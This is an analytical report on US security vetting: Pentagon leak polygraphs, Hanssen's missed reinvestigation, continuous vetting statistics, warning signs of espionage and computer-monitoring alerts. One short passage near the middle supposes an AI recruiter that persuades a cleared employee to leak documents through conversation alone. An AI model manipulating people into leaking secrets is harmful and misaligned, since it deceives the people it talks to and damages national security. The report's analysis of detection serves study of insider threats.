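In 2025 and 2026 the Pentagon turned to the polygraph to find people who had talked to reporters. In March 2025 the defense secretary's chief of staff ordered an inquiry into leaks and said it might include polygraph tests. The next month the Pentagon dismissed three senior political appointees in connection with leaks. They denied leaking and said nobody had told them exactly what they were accused of. No published polygraph result explains why the Pentagon picked them out.

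The press reported later that year that the White House had stopped some of the testing after a political appointee complained. By October 2025 officials had drafted a plan for random polygraphs of more than 5,000 people at the Pentagon's top levels. That would have turned a hunt for particular leakers into a screening program, with a much lower base rate of leakers among those tested.

About 50 Joint Staff personnel took polygraph tests in August 2026 in a narrower inquiry into reports about munitions. In *What the Pentagon's Sweeping Polygraph Hunt Has Revealed*, Schneid (2026) described the tests as a sign of how far the department would go to stop unauthorised disclosures. Brian O'Neill, a former CIA officer, wrote in Defense One that 27 years at the agency had made him wary of the certainty that polygraphs can appear to offer. As of early October, the Pentagon does not appear to have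 announced that the tests identified a leaker.

If the Pentagon does name someone, phone records or a confession containing details that only the leaker knew would be good evidence. A strong reaction on the polygraph would not be good evidence by itself. If the leaks stop, the Pentagon will not know whether the tests frightened the leaker or the leaker had nothing more to tell.

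## Checking cleared people again

A clearance decision is based on a person's past, but people change. For decades, American agencies therefore reinvestigated people who held clearances, every five years for Top Secret and traditionally every ten for Secret.

### Waiting for the next check

At each reinvestigation, the employee filled in the security questionnaire again. Investigators searched police and credit records for the years since the last check and interviewed some people who knew her. An adjudicator then weighed anything new under the same criteria as before.

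A spy recruited a month after passing one check had almost five years before the next. If recruitment is equally likely at any point in the cycle, the average wait is two and a half years, and the next check may miss the spy too. If checks come every T years and each has an independent chance q of exposing a spy, the average time to exposure is:

T × (1/q − 1/2)

A perfect check every five years would take 2.5 years on average to expose a spy. If each check caught only one spy in five, the average would be 22.5 years, which is most of a career. Checking every year would cut that to 4.5 years, but only if a spy missed by one check were still as likely to be caught by the next. Investigators who miss a spy because he keeps his money in cash will probably miss him again next year for the same reason.

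Backlogs made the wait longer. At a hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee (2024), a senator said that a Top Secret clearance had once taken about two years on average. The backlog had since fallen to about 200,000 cases. People whose reinvestigations were overdue could generally keep their access.

### Robert Hanssen's only reinvestigation

Hanssen joined the FBI in January 1976 and volunteered to spy for Soviet military intelligence in November 1979. He spied until 1981, again from 1985 to 1991, and from 1999 until his arrest in 2001. The main public account of how the bureau missed him is *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), the Justice Department inspector general's summary of a much longer classified report.

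The FBI reinvestigated Hanssen once in 25 years, in 1996. Checks every five years from the date he joined would also have fallen in 1981, 1986 and 1991. He was working for the KGB in 1986 and 1991, and over that period it paid him at least $500,000 in cash and three diamonds. The 1996 check fell in a gap of more than seven years between his second and third periods of spying, during which he made one failed approach to the Russians, in 1993. He went back to spying three years after the check.

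The check was superficial. The main investigators could not see Hanssen's personnel file, security file or credit reports. They never interviewed him and spoke mostly to references he had chosen. Their job was to collect information, not to analyse it. The FBI later conceded that "red flags" had come up and nobody had resolved them. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, this was normal for the FBI's reinvestigations at the time.

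Access to the files would have been of limited help, because Hanssen's supervisors had recorded none of his repeated mishandling of secrets in his personnel or security file. In August 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash. The supervisor dismissed the concern, and the FBI had no central office that collected such reports. Credit reports could have revealed debts, but they don't list savings. Hanssen kept up to $100,000 at a time in a gym bag in his closet and deposited much of the rest in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters.

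Robert Hanssen never took a polygraph. After the arrest of Aldrich Ames in 1994, managers in the FBI's National Security Division asked for random polygraph tests, but the bureau's leaders refused, largely because they worried about false positives. That was a reasonable concern, given how many innocent people such tests flag. A single test might well have missed Hanssen anyway.

The FBI's bigger mistake was doing so little else to check Hanssen. It never asked him for a detailed financial disclosure form or reviewed the computer logs, which would have shown him searching for his own name and address to see whether he was under investigation. Hanssen told the inspector general's staff that meaningful financial disclosure would have deterred him more than any other measure. A convicted spy's account is weak evidence, but this one is plausible because he had explained his spending with invented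 stories about family wealth. On a disclosure form, he would have had to put those stories in writing, where somebody could check them.

For years the FBI pursued an innocent CIA officer instead of Hanssen. It identified Hanssen only in late 2000, after receiving information that pointed to him, and arrested him on 18 February 2001. The bureau then added a polygraph to the reinvestigations it carried out every five years. HSToday reported on a later inspector general's review of employees whose polygraph results had suggested deception or attempts to beat the test. The FBI took an average of 357 days to investigate and settle those cases.

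### From the Navy Yard shooting to Trusted Workforce 2.0

On 16 September 2013 Aaron Alexis, an employee of a contractor with a Secret clearance, shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. He had obtained the clearance while serving in the Navy, and police arrested him twice in the following years. His next reinvestigation was still years away when he told police in Rhode Island, a few weeks before the shooting, that he was hearing voices.

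Alexis was not a spy, but his case exposed the same long gap between checks. Official reviews after the shooting recommended checking records on cleared people continuously. Automated checks could have flagged both arrests, though it is uncertain whether he would have lost his clearance over either. They might not have picked up his conversation with the police in Rhode Island, because it did not lead to an arrest.

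The government-wide reform called Trusted Workforce 2.0 began in 2018. Its first phase focused on the backlog of investigations, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025). In the early 2020s, agencies began replacing reinvestigations of national security staff with continuous vetting. Agencies scheduled 7,716 reinvestigations in the first three months of 2025 but only 73 in the three months to June 2026, when DCSA stopped offering them in most cases.

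Cleared people can still be fully reinvestigated. The Energy Department no longer does this on a fixed schedule, but it does when continuous vetting turns up questionable information, its representative told NISPPAC (2026), a committee of officials and contractors that advises on industrial security. Contractors' employees also still fill in a questionnaire every five years. It asks about things that databases may not contain, but it reveals them only if the employee answers honestly.

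### From an arrest to a decision

Continuous vetting covers criminal records, credit reports, suspicious financial activity, foreign travel, public records and terrorism databases. It should find, for example, a cleared analyst's arrest for drunk driving in another state.

When police arrest a cleared employee, they send her fingerprints to the FBI. Under a service called Rap Back, the FBI keeps the fingerprints of enrolled people on file and notifies their agency when the same prints arrive again. In March 2026 DCSA described a plan to enrol contractors' staff in phases, beginning with people whose prints had been on file since May 2018. If someone not yet enrolled is arrested, other record searches may take longer to reveal it.

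Somebody then has to make sure the record belongs to the right person. Fingerprints make this fairly easy, but debts and court judgments must be matched on details such as name, date of birth and Social Security number, so a typing error can attach a stranger's debt to the analyst or hide her own. Enrolment records can also be wrong. In January 2026, a software release made some Defense Department staff appear to have been dropped from continuous vetting, according to DCSA's *DISS Update* (2026).

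DCSA staff also consider whether the arrest matters under the clearance criteria and whether the analyst has already reported it. If she told her security officer on Monday morning, the alert adds little, and her prompt report counts in her favor. If she didn't report it, the adjudicator may worry more about that than about the arrest.

An investigator may then get the police report and speak to the analyst. An adjudicator can leave her clearance unchanged, attach conditions or begin to withdraw it. She would often keep it after a single arrest for drunk driving if she got treatment and had no further trouble.

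Before the Defense Department can revoke a contractor employee's clearance, it has to set out its case in a statement of reasons. The director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals told NISPPAC that the office's lawyers reviewed 1,024 of these statements over a year and rejected 90, almost 1 in 11, as factually or legally inaccurate. Officials had already judged these cases serious enough to pursue.

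### Enrolment and alerts in 2026

The latest public figures cover enrolment and workload much better than results.

| Measure | Latest figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the vetted workforce enrolled | 78% | Quarter to June 2026 |
| Contractors' employees enrolled | About 948,000 | September 2026 |
| DCSA's follow-up investigations of alerts | 27,000, up from 9,000 | Quarter to June 2026 |
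| Alerts handled by the Department of Homeland Security | More than 500,000 | One quarter, reported September 2026 |
| Clearances withdrawn because of alerts | Not in the council's reports | |

The enrolment and follow-up figures come from the Performance Accountability Council, and the contractor and Homeland Security figures come from *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026). Most people not yet enrolled hold posts that do not involve national security. According to DCSA, about 4.18 million people were under continuous vetting in fiscal year 2025.

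Homeland Security rated 92% of its alerts as low risk, 6% as medium and 2% as high, and took 13 days on average to review them. The high-risk group comes to about 10,000 alerts in three months. Homeland Security's total is hard to compare with DCSA's figures. DCSA covers a much larger population, but a chart from the Performance Accountability Council shows it handling fewer than 180,000 alerts in every quarter since 2022. Homeland Security may be counting every raw match, including those that DCSA would discard or combine.

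A job board's article, *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, estimates that continuous vetting produces about 1.13 new actionable alerts a quarter for every 100 people enrolled. With 4.18 million people enrolled, that would be roughly 190,000 alerts a year. If 1 enrolled person in 10,000 were a spy, which is a generous guess, and each spy set off one alert a year, about 1 alert in 450 would concern a spy. The real proportion is presumably lower, because many spies will not set off any alert.

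The government has not published a useful breakdown of alerts by subject. ClearanceJobs found that money problems outnumbered all other issues combined in appeals against clearance denials. This suggests that adjudicators object to money problems most often, but alerts may have a different mix. The director of the hearings office said that 98% of all applications and reinvestigations end favorably, but that figure doesn't measure continuous vetting because it includes new applicants and people who never had an alert.

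### Delays to the computer system

The next stage of continuous vetting depends on the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), the computer system meant to support the whole vetting process. The Defense Department began work on it in late 2016 and planned to have it fully running by 2019. It has repeatedly postponed that date, and GAO blamed the delays on unreliable schedules and cost estimates, as Defense One (2025) reported. At the Senate hearing in 2024, a senator called the program a "disaster".

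According to the Performance Accountability Council's *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*, GAO found significant progress on scheduling, cost estimates and cybersecurity in September 2025 but said the program still needed sustained leadership. A year later Jamison reported that GAO was still concerned about the schedule. The government now expects to move national security staff to the most advanced stage of continuous vetting in fiscal year 2028, if NBIS is ready.

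Even a system delivered on time could be poor at finding dangerous people. In 2017 GAO criticised ODNI for lacking plans to measure how well continuous evaluation, the forerunner of continuous vetting, was performing. The published statistics still reveal little about how well the system finds dangerous people. They usefully separate alerts that contained new information from those that repeated what an agency already knew, but an unreported speeding fine and an unreported payment from a foreign government could both count as new information.

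A better measure would follow a sample of alerts to their outcomes and compare those outcomes with the findings of a traditional reinvestigation of the same people. Agencies could also insert test records to see how many reached a security officer. Without such tests, a rise in alerts could mean that more staff are in trouble, that the searches have improved or that the software is making more bad matches. The council itself rated progress on managing risk as "Poor" in mid-2026 because delays in improving continuous vetting had limited its effectiveness.

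### What a record check can find

Continuous vetting is probably better than reinvestigation at catching events that leave a prompt and accurate record. If police arrest a cleared employee the week after she passes a check, her agency may learn of it within days instead of years. The same is true of a bankruptcy or a court judgment over a debt. Debt and unreported foreign travel can matter for counterintelligence, since a recruiter can offer money to someone in debt and the travel may conceal a meeting.

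A capable handler can avoid creating most of these records, for example by paying in small amounts of cash, in gifts, or not at all. Ana Montes spied for Cuba mainly out of conviction, so a search for unexplained income would have been unlikely to find her. Credit bureaus and police databases don't record that someone has come to sympathize with a foreign government, describes her work in private messages, or does small favors for a new friend.

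Continuous vetting might have done somewhat better against Hanssen. By 1999 he had credit card debts, car loans, bank loans and school fees, and he had gone back to the KGB partly for money. But if he was paying his bills on time, his credit report might not have triggered an alert. He also usually dealt in cash, and although large cash deposits can prompt a bank to file a report, smaller ones may not. His computer searches, if audited, would have been much stronger evidence than his debts.

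The Performance Accountability Council's latest progress report and supplementary statistics mention no espionage case that began with a continuous-vetting alert. There may have been no such case, or agencies may have kept one secret. An alert may also have helped in an inquiry that started with something else. The public evidence so far supports continuous vetting as a way to find arrests and money troubles sooner, but does not show that it finds spies.

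People's own reports give more direct evidence of recruitment attempts than record searches do. Contractors sent DCSA more than 22,000 reports of suspicious contacts in fiscal year 2025, from which it identified about 2,900 incidents of foreign entities seeking sensitive information or technology (ExecutiveGov's *DCSA Report Examines Foreign Attempts to Access US Tech* (2026)). In 28% of these incidents, the foreign entity approached an expert, often asking for a consultation or a peer review. A record search would rarely find an emailed request like this, but the recipient could report it the same day.

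An AI recruiter that relied on conversation would be similarly hard to find. If it paid an employee through a bank or persuaded her to travel abroad, continuous vetting might pick up the payment or the trip. If it convinced her that a colleague needed a document, or that leaking one would prevent a disaster, there might be no trace in any outside database until after she had acted.

### Privacy and the cost of mistakes

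The main privacy objection is that continuous vetting turns an occasional inspection into permanent monitoring. Under the old system an employee knew roughly when investigators would look at her finances. Now her employer may learn of a missed loan payment before she has had a chance to fix it, and the records it receives can be wrong. Someone in difficulty might also avoid asking for help if she thinks it will create a record.

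The government defends repeated checks largely on the grounds of consent. According to Biometric Update's *TSA moves toward FBI national security checks as audit exposes identity failures*, federal law requires written consent before agencies obtain criminal history records for national security checks and limits how they can use those records. Applicants sign releases. The government can also argue that investigators have always looked at arrests and debts, and that finding a problem early may allow an employee to deal with it before she loses her clearance.

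Consent is a weaker safeguard when refusing means losing a job, and it does not correct a false match. The same article describes an audit of a separate vetting scheme for airport workers. Screeners had used inaccurate identity information and had failed to enrol some workers in continuous criminal checks. Faults like these could lead a scheme to investigate the wrong person and miss someone who should be investigated.

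Even correct alerts can harm innocent people if nobody resolves them. A contractors' representative told NISPPAC in September 2026 that open alerts had kept some employees from moving to new posts or programs. She asked DCSA to publish expected processing times and to involve company security officers, who often know the employees and can reach them quickly. DCSA said it was collecting more data on how it resolves alerts and had struggled to contact some of the people concerned.

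Searching more databases would make these problems worse without revealing much about persuasion. An agency would need to read an employee's private messages to find her growing sympathy for a foreign government or her reliance on a chatbot. Most of the messages it read would come from loyal people, and it would still miss any conversation held in person or on a device it didn't know about.

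## Warning signs seen before espionage

Colleagues, friends and relatives can notice things that no record search will find, such as heavy drinking, a grudge against a supervisor or a habit of reading files that have nothing to do with the job. Security staff call these behavioral indicators, meaning observable conduct they believe is more common among people who become harmful insiders. Nearly all the research on them looks back at the earlier conduct of known spies.

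### The Defense Department's databases of spies

In 1986, after the arrest of the Navy spy John Walker, the Defense Department set up PERSEREC, a centre for research on personnel security. It keeps a database of Americans who spied or tried to. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) analysed the first 117 people, covering 1945 to 1990. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) extended the analysis to 209. Both studies relied mainly on press reports, biographies and other public sources.

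| Began spying | People | Money the only or main motive | Divided loyalties the only or main motive | Volunteered | Held a clearance at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 30 | 15 | 34 of 67 | 51 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 47 | 13 | 47 of 74 | 50 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 25 | 24 | 39 of 66 | 37 |

These are Herbig's counts, with the clearance levels added together. She uses "divided loyalties" to mean putting a commitment to another country or cause before the United States. Among people who began spying since 1990, divided loyalties were the main motive almost as often as money.

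Money was a motive for 37 of the 67 people in Herbig's latest group, or 55%. Her summary puts the figure at 28%, but that is money's share of all 134 motives she recorded for the group, so it can exaggerate the decline of money as a motive.

Over the whole period, 120 people volunteered and 87 were recruited, so volunteers made up 58%, well below the 70% in the Defense Department's training sheet. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of the 87, and relatives or friends recruited the other 30, about a third.

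Of the 209 people, 138 held a clearance when they began spying. That figure only roughly indicates how many turned after the government had vetted them. Some may have agreed to spy first and then looked for a cleared job, as Kendall Myers did. A Cuban official recruited him and his wife Gwendolyn in the late 1970s and told him to find work in Washington that would give him access to secrets. He joined the State Department as an analyst in 1985. But 12 of the 62 people without a clearance used secrets they remembered or had kept from an earlier job, so most or all of those 12 had once passed vetting.

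The database also includes people who weren't insiders, such as a truck driver, a pizza parlor clerk and people who broke export laws. Of the 62 people without a clearance, 21 relied on an accomplice who had access. So a security office can't use the database directly to estimate how its own staff would behave before spying.

### Interviews with convicted spies

In Project Slammer, American intelligence agencies had researchers interview convicted spies, assess them psychologically and talk to people who had known them while they were spying. The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990) describes the findings up to the end of 1989. All the spies studied by then were men, and most had volunteered to spy.

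The typical subject thought he was special and deserved better. He saw no easier way out of his situation than espionage, which he considered a victimless crime. He also mentally separated his spying from his ordinary work, which he thought he still did well. Someone who thinks this way may remain a conscientious employee, so his colleagues have little to notice.

The spies "almost invariably" first thought of espionage after they had reached a position of trust. This agrees with the clearance figures and supports watching people after hiring as well as screening them beforehand. The spies also said they could easily make up explanations for new wealth or foreign travel, and that the people who asked rarely challenged them.

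Spies often told people close to them what they were doing, and sometimes involved them in it. A former wife or friend may therefore know about the crime itself, and that knowledge is much stronger evidence than a difficult personality. William Kampiles, who had briefly worked at the CIA, sold a satellite manual to the Soviet Union for $3,000 in 1978. According to DHRA, the Defense Department's personnel agency, he bragged to friends about his dealings with the Russians, and he came under suspicion partly because he had written to a CIA employee about meeting a Soviet official.

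The interim report gives no number of interviewees, so "often" could mean most of them or only a few. The spies described their earlier state of mind only after their arrest, and Herbig warns that caught spies tend to take a generous view of their own motives. Many loyal people also think they are special and deserve better, but the project did not interview any of them for comparison. The report calls the polygraph the most consistently effective security measure, again without figures. The interviewees had all been caught, so they could not include a spy who had passed the test and escaped detection.

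### The critical path

Shaw and Sellers (2015), in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, combined findings like these into a sequence with four elements.

- **Predisposition** is what a person brings to the job, such as alcoholism, a record of breaking rules or contact with an adversary.
- **Stress** comes from events such as a divorce, debts or a bad performance review.
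- **Concerning behavior** is what other people can see, for example quarrels, security violations or unreported travel.
- **Poor organisational response** means that managers ignore the problem or handle it so badly that they make it worse.

According to the model, the risk of a hostile act rises as these elements accumulate, but only a tiny share of employees show all of them, and a helpful manager may dissuade even an employee who does. Shaw and Sellers illustrate stress with Thomas Dolce, an Army civilian employee convicted of espionage. His mother died suddenly, and about a year later doctors diagnosed his wife with cancer. He did most of his spying during the three years of her illness.

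The model describes many known cases well, but there is little statistical evidence that it can identify future ones. Shaw and Sellers write that the elements seem to appear in roughly the order given, citing an unpublished 2010 analysis by Rhiannon Weaver, but later in the article they list that order among hypotheses that research could test.

The model's developers have since turned it into a score, which mostly adds up points for each factor. In a pilot comparison, the mean score was 14.8 for employees thought to be trustworthy, 27.0 for people referred for investigation and 51.7 for proven offenders. Even a poor scale might produce this pattern, because investigators examine a proven offender's whole life and nobody does the same for a loyal employee. The averages also don't show how many loyal employees score as high as an offender. The developers, who charge for training people to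 use the score, call these results preliminary and acknowledge that they haven't fully validated the model. Shaw, in *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, credits practitioners with a critical role in the model's development. That may be why it matches their experience, which is mostly of people who came to somebody's attention.

### Which signs researchers recorded

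The published figures come from several different groups of offenders, not all of them spies.

| Sign | How often recorded | Group | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immoderate drinking | 25 of 117 | American spies, 1945–1990 | Colleagues, family, police |
| Illegal drug use | 23 of 117 | Same | Friends, family |
| Debts as a reason for spying | 21 of 117 | Same | Creditors, spouse |
| Frequent gambling | At least 10 of 117 | Same | Friends, family |
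| Difficulties with alcohol | 20 of 24 | Convicted spies | Colleagues, family, police |
| A bad experience at work before contacting a foreign government | 78% | Insiders in Weaver's analysis | Supervisors, colleagues |
| Conduct that had come to the employer's attention | 80% | People who attacked computer systems | Managers, colleagues |
| Someone else knew of the plan | 31% | Insider attacks in finance | Mostly colleagues |

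The first four rows come from Wood and Wiskoff and the rest from Shaw and Sellers. The last column is partly a matter of judgment. Only the last two signs imply that somebody had noticed, and the figures for both come from computer crime rather than espionage.

Wood and Wiskoff found a drinking problem in 21% of spies, while the study of 24 spies found one in 83%, which shows how unreliable such counts are. Wood and Wiskoff recorded a problem only when public sources clearly established it, so they probably missed many. The other study looked more closely and may have used a broader definition. Nine of the 24 also drank more while they were spying, so espionage may have partly caused the drinking for some of them.

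### Supervisors who saw the signs

Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. In 2022 and 2023 he posted classified documents to an online chat group, and the FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21. The Air Force inspector general's report, published that December, found that members of his unit had known of as many as four suspicious incidents.

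Jack Teixeira's colleagues had seen him reading intelligence that he didn't need for his job. In September 2022 he was caught taking notes from classified material, and nobody checked what happened to the notes. A supervisor later ordered him to stop his "deep dives" into intelligence, but he was seen doing it again in January 2023. A few people knew most of this and deliberately kept the full story from security officials because they feared the officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that if any one of three people had come forward, the leaks might have ended months earlier. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, and a judge sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison.

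Teixeira's copying of secrets by hand was a less obvious warning sign at the time than it seems now. His unit's leaders had encouraged support staff to attend intelligence briefings to understand the mission, which made it harder to tell when someone had no work reason to read a document. He was also a leaker with no handler, not a recruited insider. But copying secrets is much more directly connected to the crime than drinking or debt, and his coworkers saw him do it.

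Chelsea Manning's supervisors passed on their concerns about her. Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave a huge collection of classified files to WikiLeaks in 2010. According to Shaw and Sellers, the Army had already reprimanded her for posting a video of the inside of a secure facility. It ignored a supervisor's recommendation to discharge her and psychological advice not to send her abroad. After a violent episode, it took away her weapon but let her keep her access to classified material.

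### How many loyal colleagues show the same signs

To judge how useful a warning sign is, a security office needs to know how common it is among loyal employees as well as among spies. Researchers seldom measure both. Wood and Wiskoff did not statistically compare spies with the general public, and noted that the rise in drug use among spies might simply reflect a rise across society.

Suppose that 80% of spies and 10% of other employees show a certain warning sign, and that 1 employee in 1,000 is a spy. In an agency of 10,000 people, 8 of the 10 spies would show the sign, and so would 999 of the 9,990 other employees. The chance that someone with the sign is a spy would be 8 in 1,007, or about 0.8%.

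The 10% in this example is invented, and for many signs it is too low. Weaver's category of bad experiences at work included a poor review, a stressful office and trouble with colleagues. If 60% of loyal employees had at least one such experience over a similar period, finding that an employee had one would raise the chance that she is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.3 in 1,000. If 78% of loyal employees had one, the finding would not raise the chance.

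Defenders of the critical path can reply that the model looks for an accumulation of signs, so nobody should judge a person on just one. This reply is strong in principle. If the office looked for three independent signs, each as common as the one in the example, about 5 spies and 10 loyal employees would show all three, so one in three of those flagged would be a spy.

But the signs on the critical path are unlikely to be independent. Divorce can bring debt, drinking and quarrels at work in the same year, for loyal people as much as for spies. If about 500 of the 999 loyal employees with the first sign also had the second, fewer than 2% of the people with both signs would be spies, even if all 8 spies had both.

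A warning sign that is rare among loyal employees can be more useful than a common one, even if most spies never show it. Suppose an office has 10 spies among 10,000 employees, and that 30% of spies but only 1 in 1,000 loyal employees are seen copying secrets they don't need. The office would find 3 spies and about 10 loyal employees, so nearly a quarter of the people it looked into would be spies. This is a reason to concentrate on conduct like Teixeira's note-taking rather than on personal troubles, although the person may already have done some of the damage by the time the conduct is seen.

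### Hindsight and the spies nobody caught

Once people know that someone was a spy, they can reinterpret almost anything in that person's life as a warning sign. Shaw and Sellers apply their model to Benedict Arnold, the American general who went over to the British in 1780, citing his fights, lawsuits, war injuries and complaints to Congress. The model fits him, but it would probably also fit some officers of the same army who stayed loyal. Shaw and Sellers also treat Ana Montes's travel as significant, including summers with her family in Puerto Rico and a student year in Madrid, where they suggest Cuba may have recruited her. Herbig writes that a fellow graduate student recruited her later.

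Shaw and Sellers write that hindsight often suggests there was "writing on the wall", but that missed cases are rarely just a matter of ignoring visible clues. One way to reduce hindsight bias would be to give assessors the files of spies and loyal colleagues, cut off at the same stage of their careers, without revealing who had spied. Even then, a spy's file might be thicker because somebody had suspected him.

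The databases also leave out spies who were never caught. If drinking or careless talk helps investigators catch spies, these signs will be more common in the databases than among spies in general. Wood and Wiskoff's figures suggest this may be so. Of the 35 people stopped at their first attempt, 49% had used drugs or drunk to excess, compared with 27% of the 82 who passed information. But those stopped at their first attempt were mostly young servicemen who volunteered to spy in the 1980s, so some of the gap may reflect their age and background.

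In the 1992 database, only 3 of the 43 recruited insiders were stopped at their first attempt at espionage, compared with 32 of the 73 volunteers. A volunteer has to approach a buyer, often by contacting an embassy that the FBI is watching, and the buyer may turn out to be an undercover agent. Many of those early arrests are therefore little evidence of whether colleagues noticed anything.

### Why colleagues do not report

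Employees may not report a colleague's warning signs because they fear wrecking the person's career or suffering retaliation, or because they believe managers favor the person, according to Shaw and Sellers. Even when someone reports them, privacy rules and poor communication between offices can keep the information from anyone who could combine it with other reports.

A 2003 PERSEREC study by Suzanne Wood and Joanne Marshall-Mies found that supervisors and coworkers were willing to report conduct clearly connected to security, such as passing documents to an unauthorised person, but were reluctant to report personal problems such as drinking. In a 2005 follow-up study, researchers therefore worked with counterintelligence specialists on a short list of conduct that employees should always report.

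This reluctance is partly reasonable. In the worked example, someone who reported every colleague with the sign would be wrong about espionage more than 99% of the time, and those colleagues would suffer for it. The unit members who protected Teixeira had much less excuse, because they knew he had repeatedly broken security rules.

Wood and Wiskoff write that coworkers who reported inappropriate behavior had helped to catch several spies. They don't say how many spies were caught this way, or how many similar reports concerned innocent people, so readers can't work out how often a report is right.

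### Help instead of accusation

Supporters of behavioral indicators say that a sign should prompt a conversation or a discreet inquiry, not a conviction. If a manager offers 1,007 troubled employees debt advice or treatment for alcoholism, the 999 who are not spies may also benefit, so the offer could be worth making even if it never prevented any espionage.

Kinder treatment may also prevent some harm. Shaw and Sellers cite research in which dismissed employees committed more than 80% of acts of sabotage against critical computer systems. They also describe a chief information officer whose company dismissed him for monitoring executives' messages. He attacked its systems several years later and said he did it because security staff had treated him rudely and humiliated him. Some of the spies in Project Slammer had thought about turning themselves in but did not know how to do it without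 severe punishment.

None of this proves that help stops people from spying. Employers may have dismissed the saboteurs because they were already dangerous, and a convicted hacker has a motive to blame his employer. The CIA put Douglas Groat, an expert on codes, on paid leave in 1993 because it thought he was a security risk. DHRA's summary of his case says he tried to extort money from the agency in 1996, was fired, and gave secrets to two foreign governments in 1997. Nobody knows whether the CIA could have prevented this by treating him differently.

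Help for employees also has to be separate enough from security for them to trust it. If an employee who asks for debt advice finds the request in her clearance file, her colleagues will learn to hide their debts. The office could have counsellors report only threats and evidence of actual violations, though it would then sometimes miss an early clue.

### Spies who gave colleagues little to notice

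Spies who act out of conviction are especially hard to detect with this approach because they may show neither debts nor unexplained wealth. Wood and Wiskoff found that ideological spies were few but generally spied for longer than others. Herbig's figures suggest that divided loyalties have become more important since then. Of the people who began spying after 1990, 68% received no payment.

Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers spied for Cuba for about thirty years. Kendall memorised material at work or took notes home, and when he took home a classified document he returned it the next morning. Gwendolyn sometimes passed papers to a Cuban agent by swapping shopping carts in a supermarket. Before Kendall joined the State Department, the couple had grown marijuana in their basement and travelled illegally to Cuba. A background investigator might have discovered this, but his later colleagues had no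 particular reason to look for it.

Marta Velazquez was even less conspicuous. Cuban intelligence recruited her in 1983 while she was a graduate student. She recruited Montes, a fellow student, and went on to work as a lawyer for several federal agencies. Herbig describes no drinking, debt or complaint from a colleague that led investigators to her. The FBI learned about her in 2002, when Montes named her after pleading guilty.

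## Monitoring computer use and following up alerts

Marta Velazquez gave her colleagues little to notice. But a spy who takes secrets from a computer usually has to open the files first, and an agency that monitors its networks can record the access, whatever the spy's motives.

### How Manning's leak led to Executive Order 13587

Chelsea Manning's job in Iraq gave her authorised access to the networks holding the files she gave WikiLeaks in 2010. She copied hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables. The authorities learned what she had done from Adrian Lamo, a hacker she had told, and not from a computer alert. A court martial sentenced her to 35 years in prison in 2013, and President Obama commuted the sentence in 2017.

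Obama signed Executive Order 13587 on 7 October 2011. Dark Reading's *Executive order is designed to secure information sharing* linked it to the WikiLeaks releases and noted that some agencies already restricted removable storage devices. The order covers sharing secrets as well as protecting them, because the government still wanted agencies to see each other's intelligence. Every agency with a classified network must appoint a responsible senior official, run an insider-threat program and assess its own compliance, according to DVIDS's *Obama Announces New Classified Information Safeguards*.

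The White House's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012) requires each agency to be able to gather information about threats, analyse it centrally and respond to it. Agencies must also monitor employees' use of classified networks and train the workforce to recognise insider threats. Insider-threat program staff need training in counterintelligence and security, and agency heads must give them access to "all relevant databases and files" (quoted in beSpacific's *National Insider Threat Policy*).

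The program also needs a way to pass on serious cases. Under a 1994 law, an agency must tell the FBI immediately if it has information that someone may have disclosed secrets to a foreign power.

GAO examined six parts of the Defense Department in 2015 and found that all six had begun to apply the minimum standards, but only three had established a baseline of normal computer activity to help them recognise unusual activity.

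### One alert from start to finish

Suppose an analyst who studies shipping in Southeast Asia usually opens about 30 reports a day. One evening she opens 300 on missile defense and prints 40.

Monitoring software compares her activity that Tuesday evening with her own past activity and with her teammates' activity the same day. Each comparison makes up for a weakness in the other. If she had been copying secrets every week since she joined, Tuesday might look normal for her but would still look odd beside her teammates' activity. In a crisis, the whole team might read far more than usual, and comparing its members with one another would prevent many needless alerts.

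When the software raises an alert, a member of the program's staff checks it against personnel and security records. These may show that the employee moved to a missile project last week, or that she has handed in her notice and has two recent security violations. Some programs initially replace the employee's name with a code. Nextgov's opinion article *From trusted insider to threat* (2025) recommends that agencies require this because it reduces bias. The code can't hide her identity for long, though, because somebody has to know who she is to look up her project.

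The program's analyst might settle the alert in five minutes by calling the employee's supervisor, but the call might also warn the employee if she is guilty. The analyst may therefore first check what the employee opened and whether she tried to copy it elsewhere. If the records show that a new assignment explains the activity, the analyst closes the alert and notes the reason. If nothing explains it, the office can open an inquiry, ask security officials to review her clearance or refer the case to the FBI.

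Computer logs helped investigators date the actions of Mariam Thompson, a linguist with a Top Secret clearance. According to the *Thompson Affidavit*, her activity on a classified network changed notably from 30 December 2019, the day after American airstrikes on Iranian-backed forces in Iraq. The FBI arrested her about two months later, and she eventually pleaded guilty to passing secrets to a man she believed had ties to Hezbollah. The logs may have prompted the investigation, or investigators may have pulled them after a tip.

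### A hundred false alerts a day

Software that wrongly flags one loyal user in 1,000 each day produces 100 false alerts a day in an organisation with 100,000 users. This table assumes that each alert takes an hour to review, analysts work eight hours a day and there are 250 working days in a year.

| Loyal users flagged each day | False alerts a day | Analysts needed | Loyal users flagged at least once a year |
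|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 125 | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 12 or 13 | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1 or 2 | 2.5% |

The last column also assumes that errors fall on people at random. In practice the same few people, such as system administrators, may set off many of the alerts, and the software would then flag fewer people overall.

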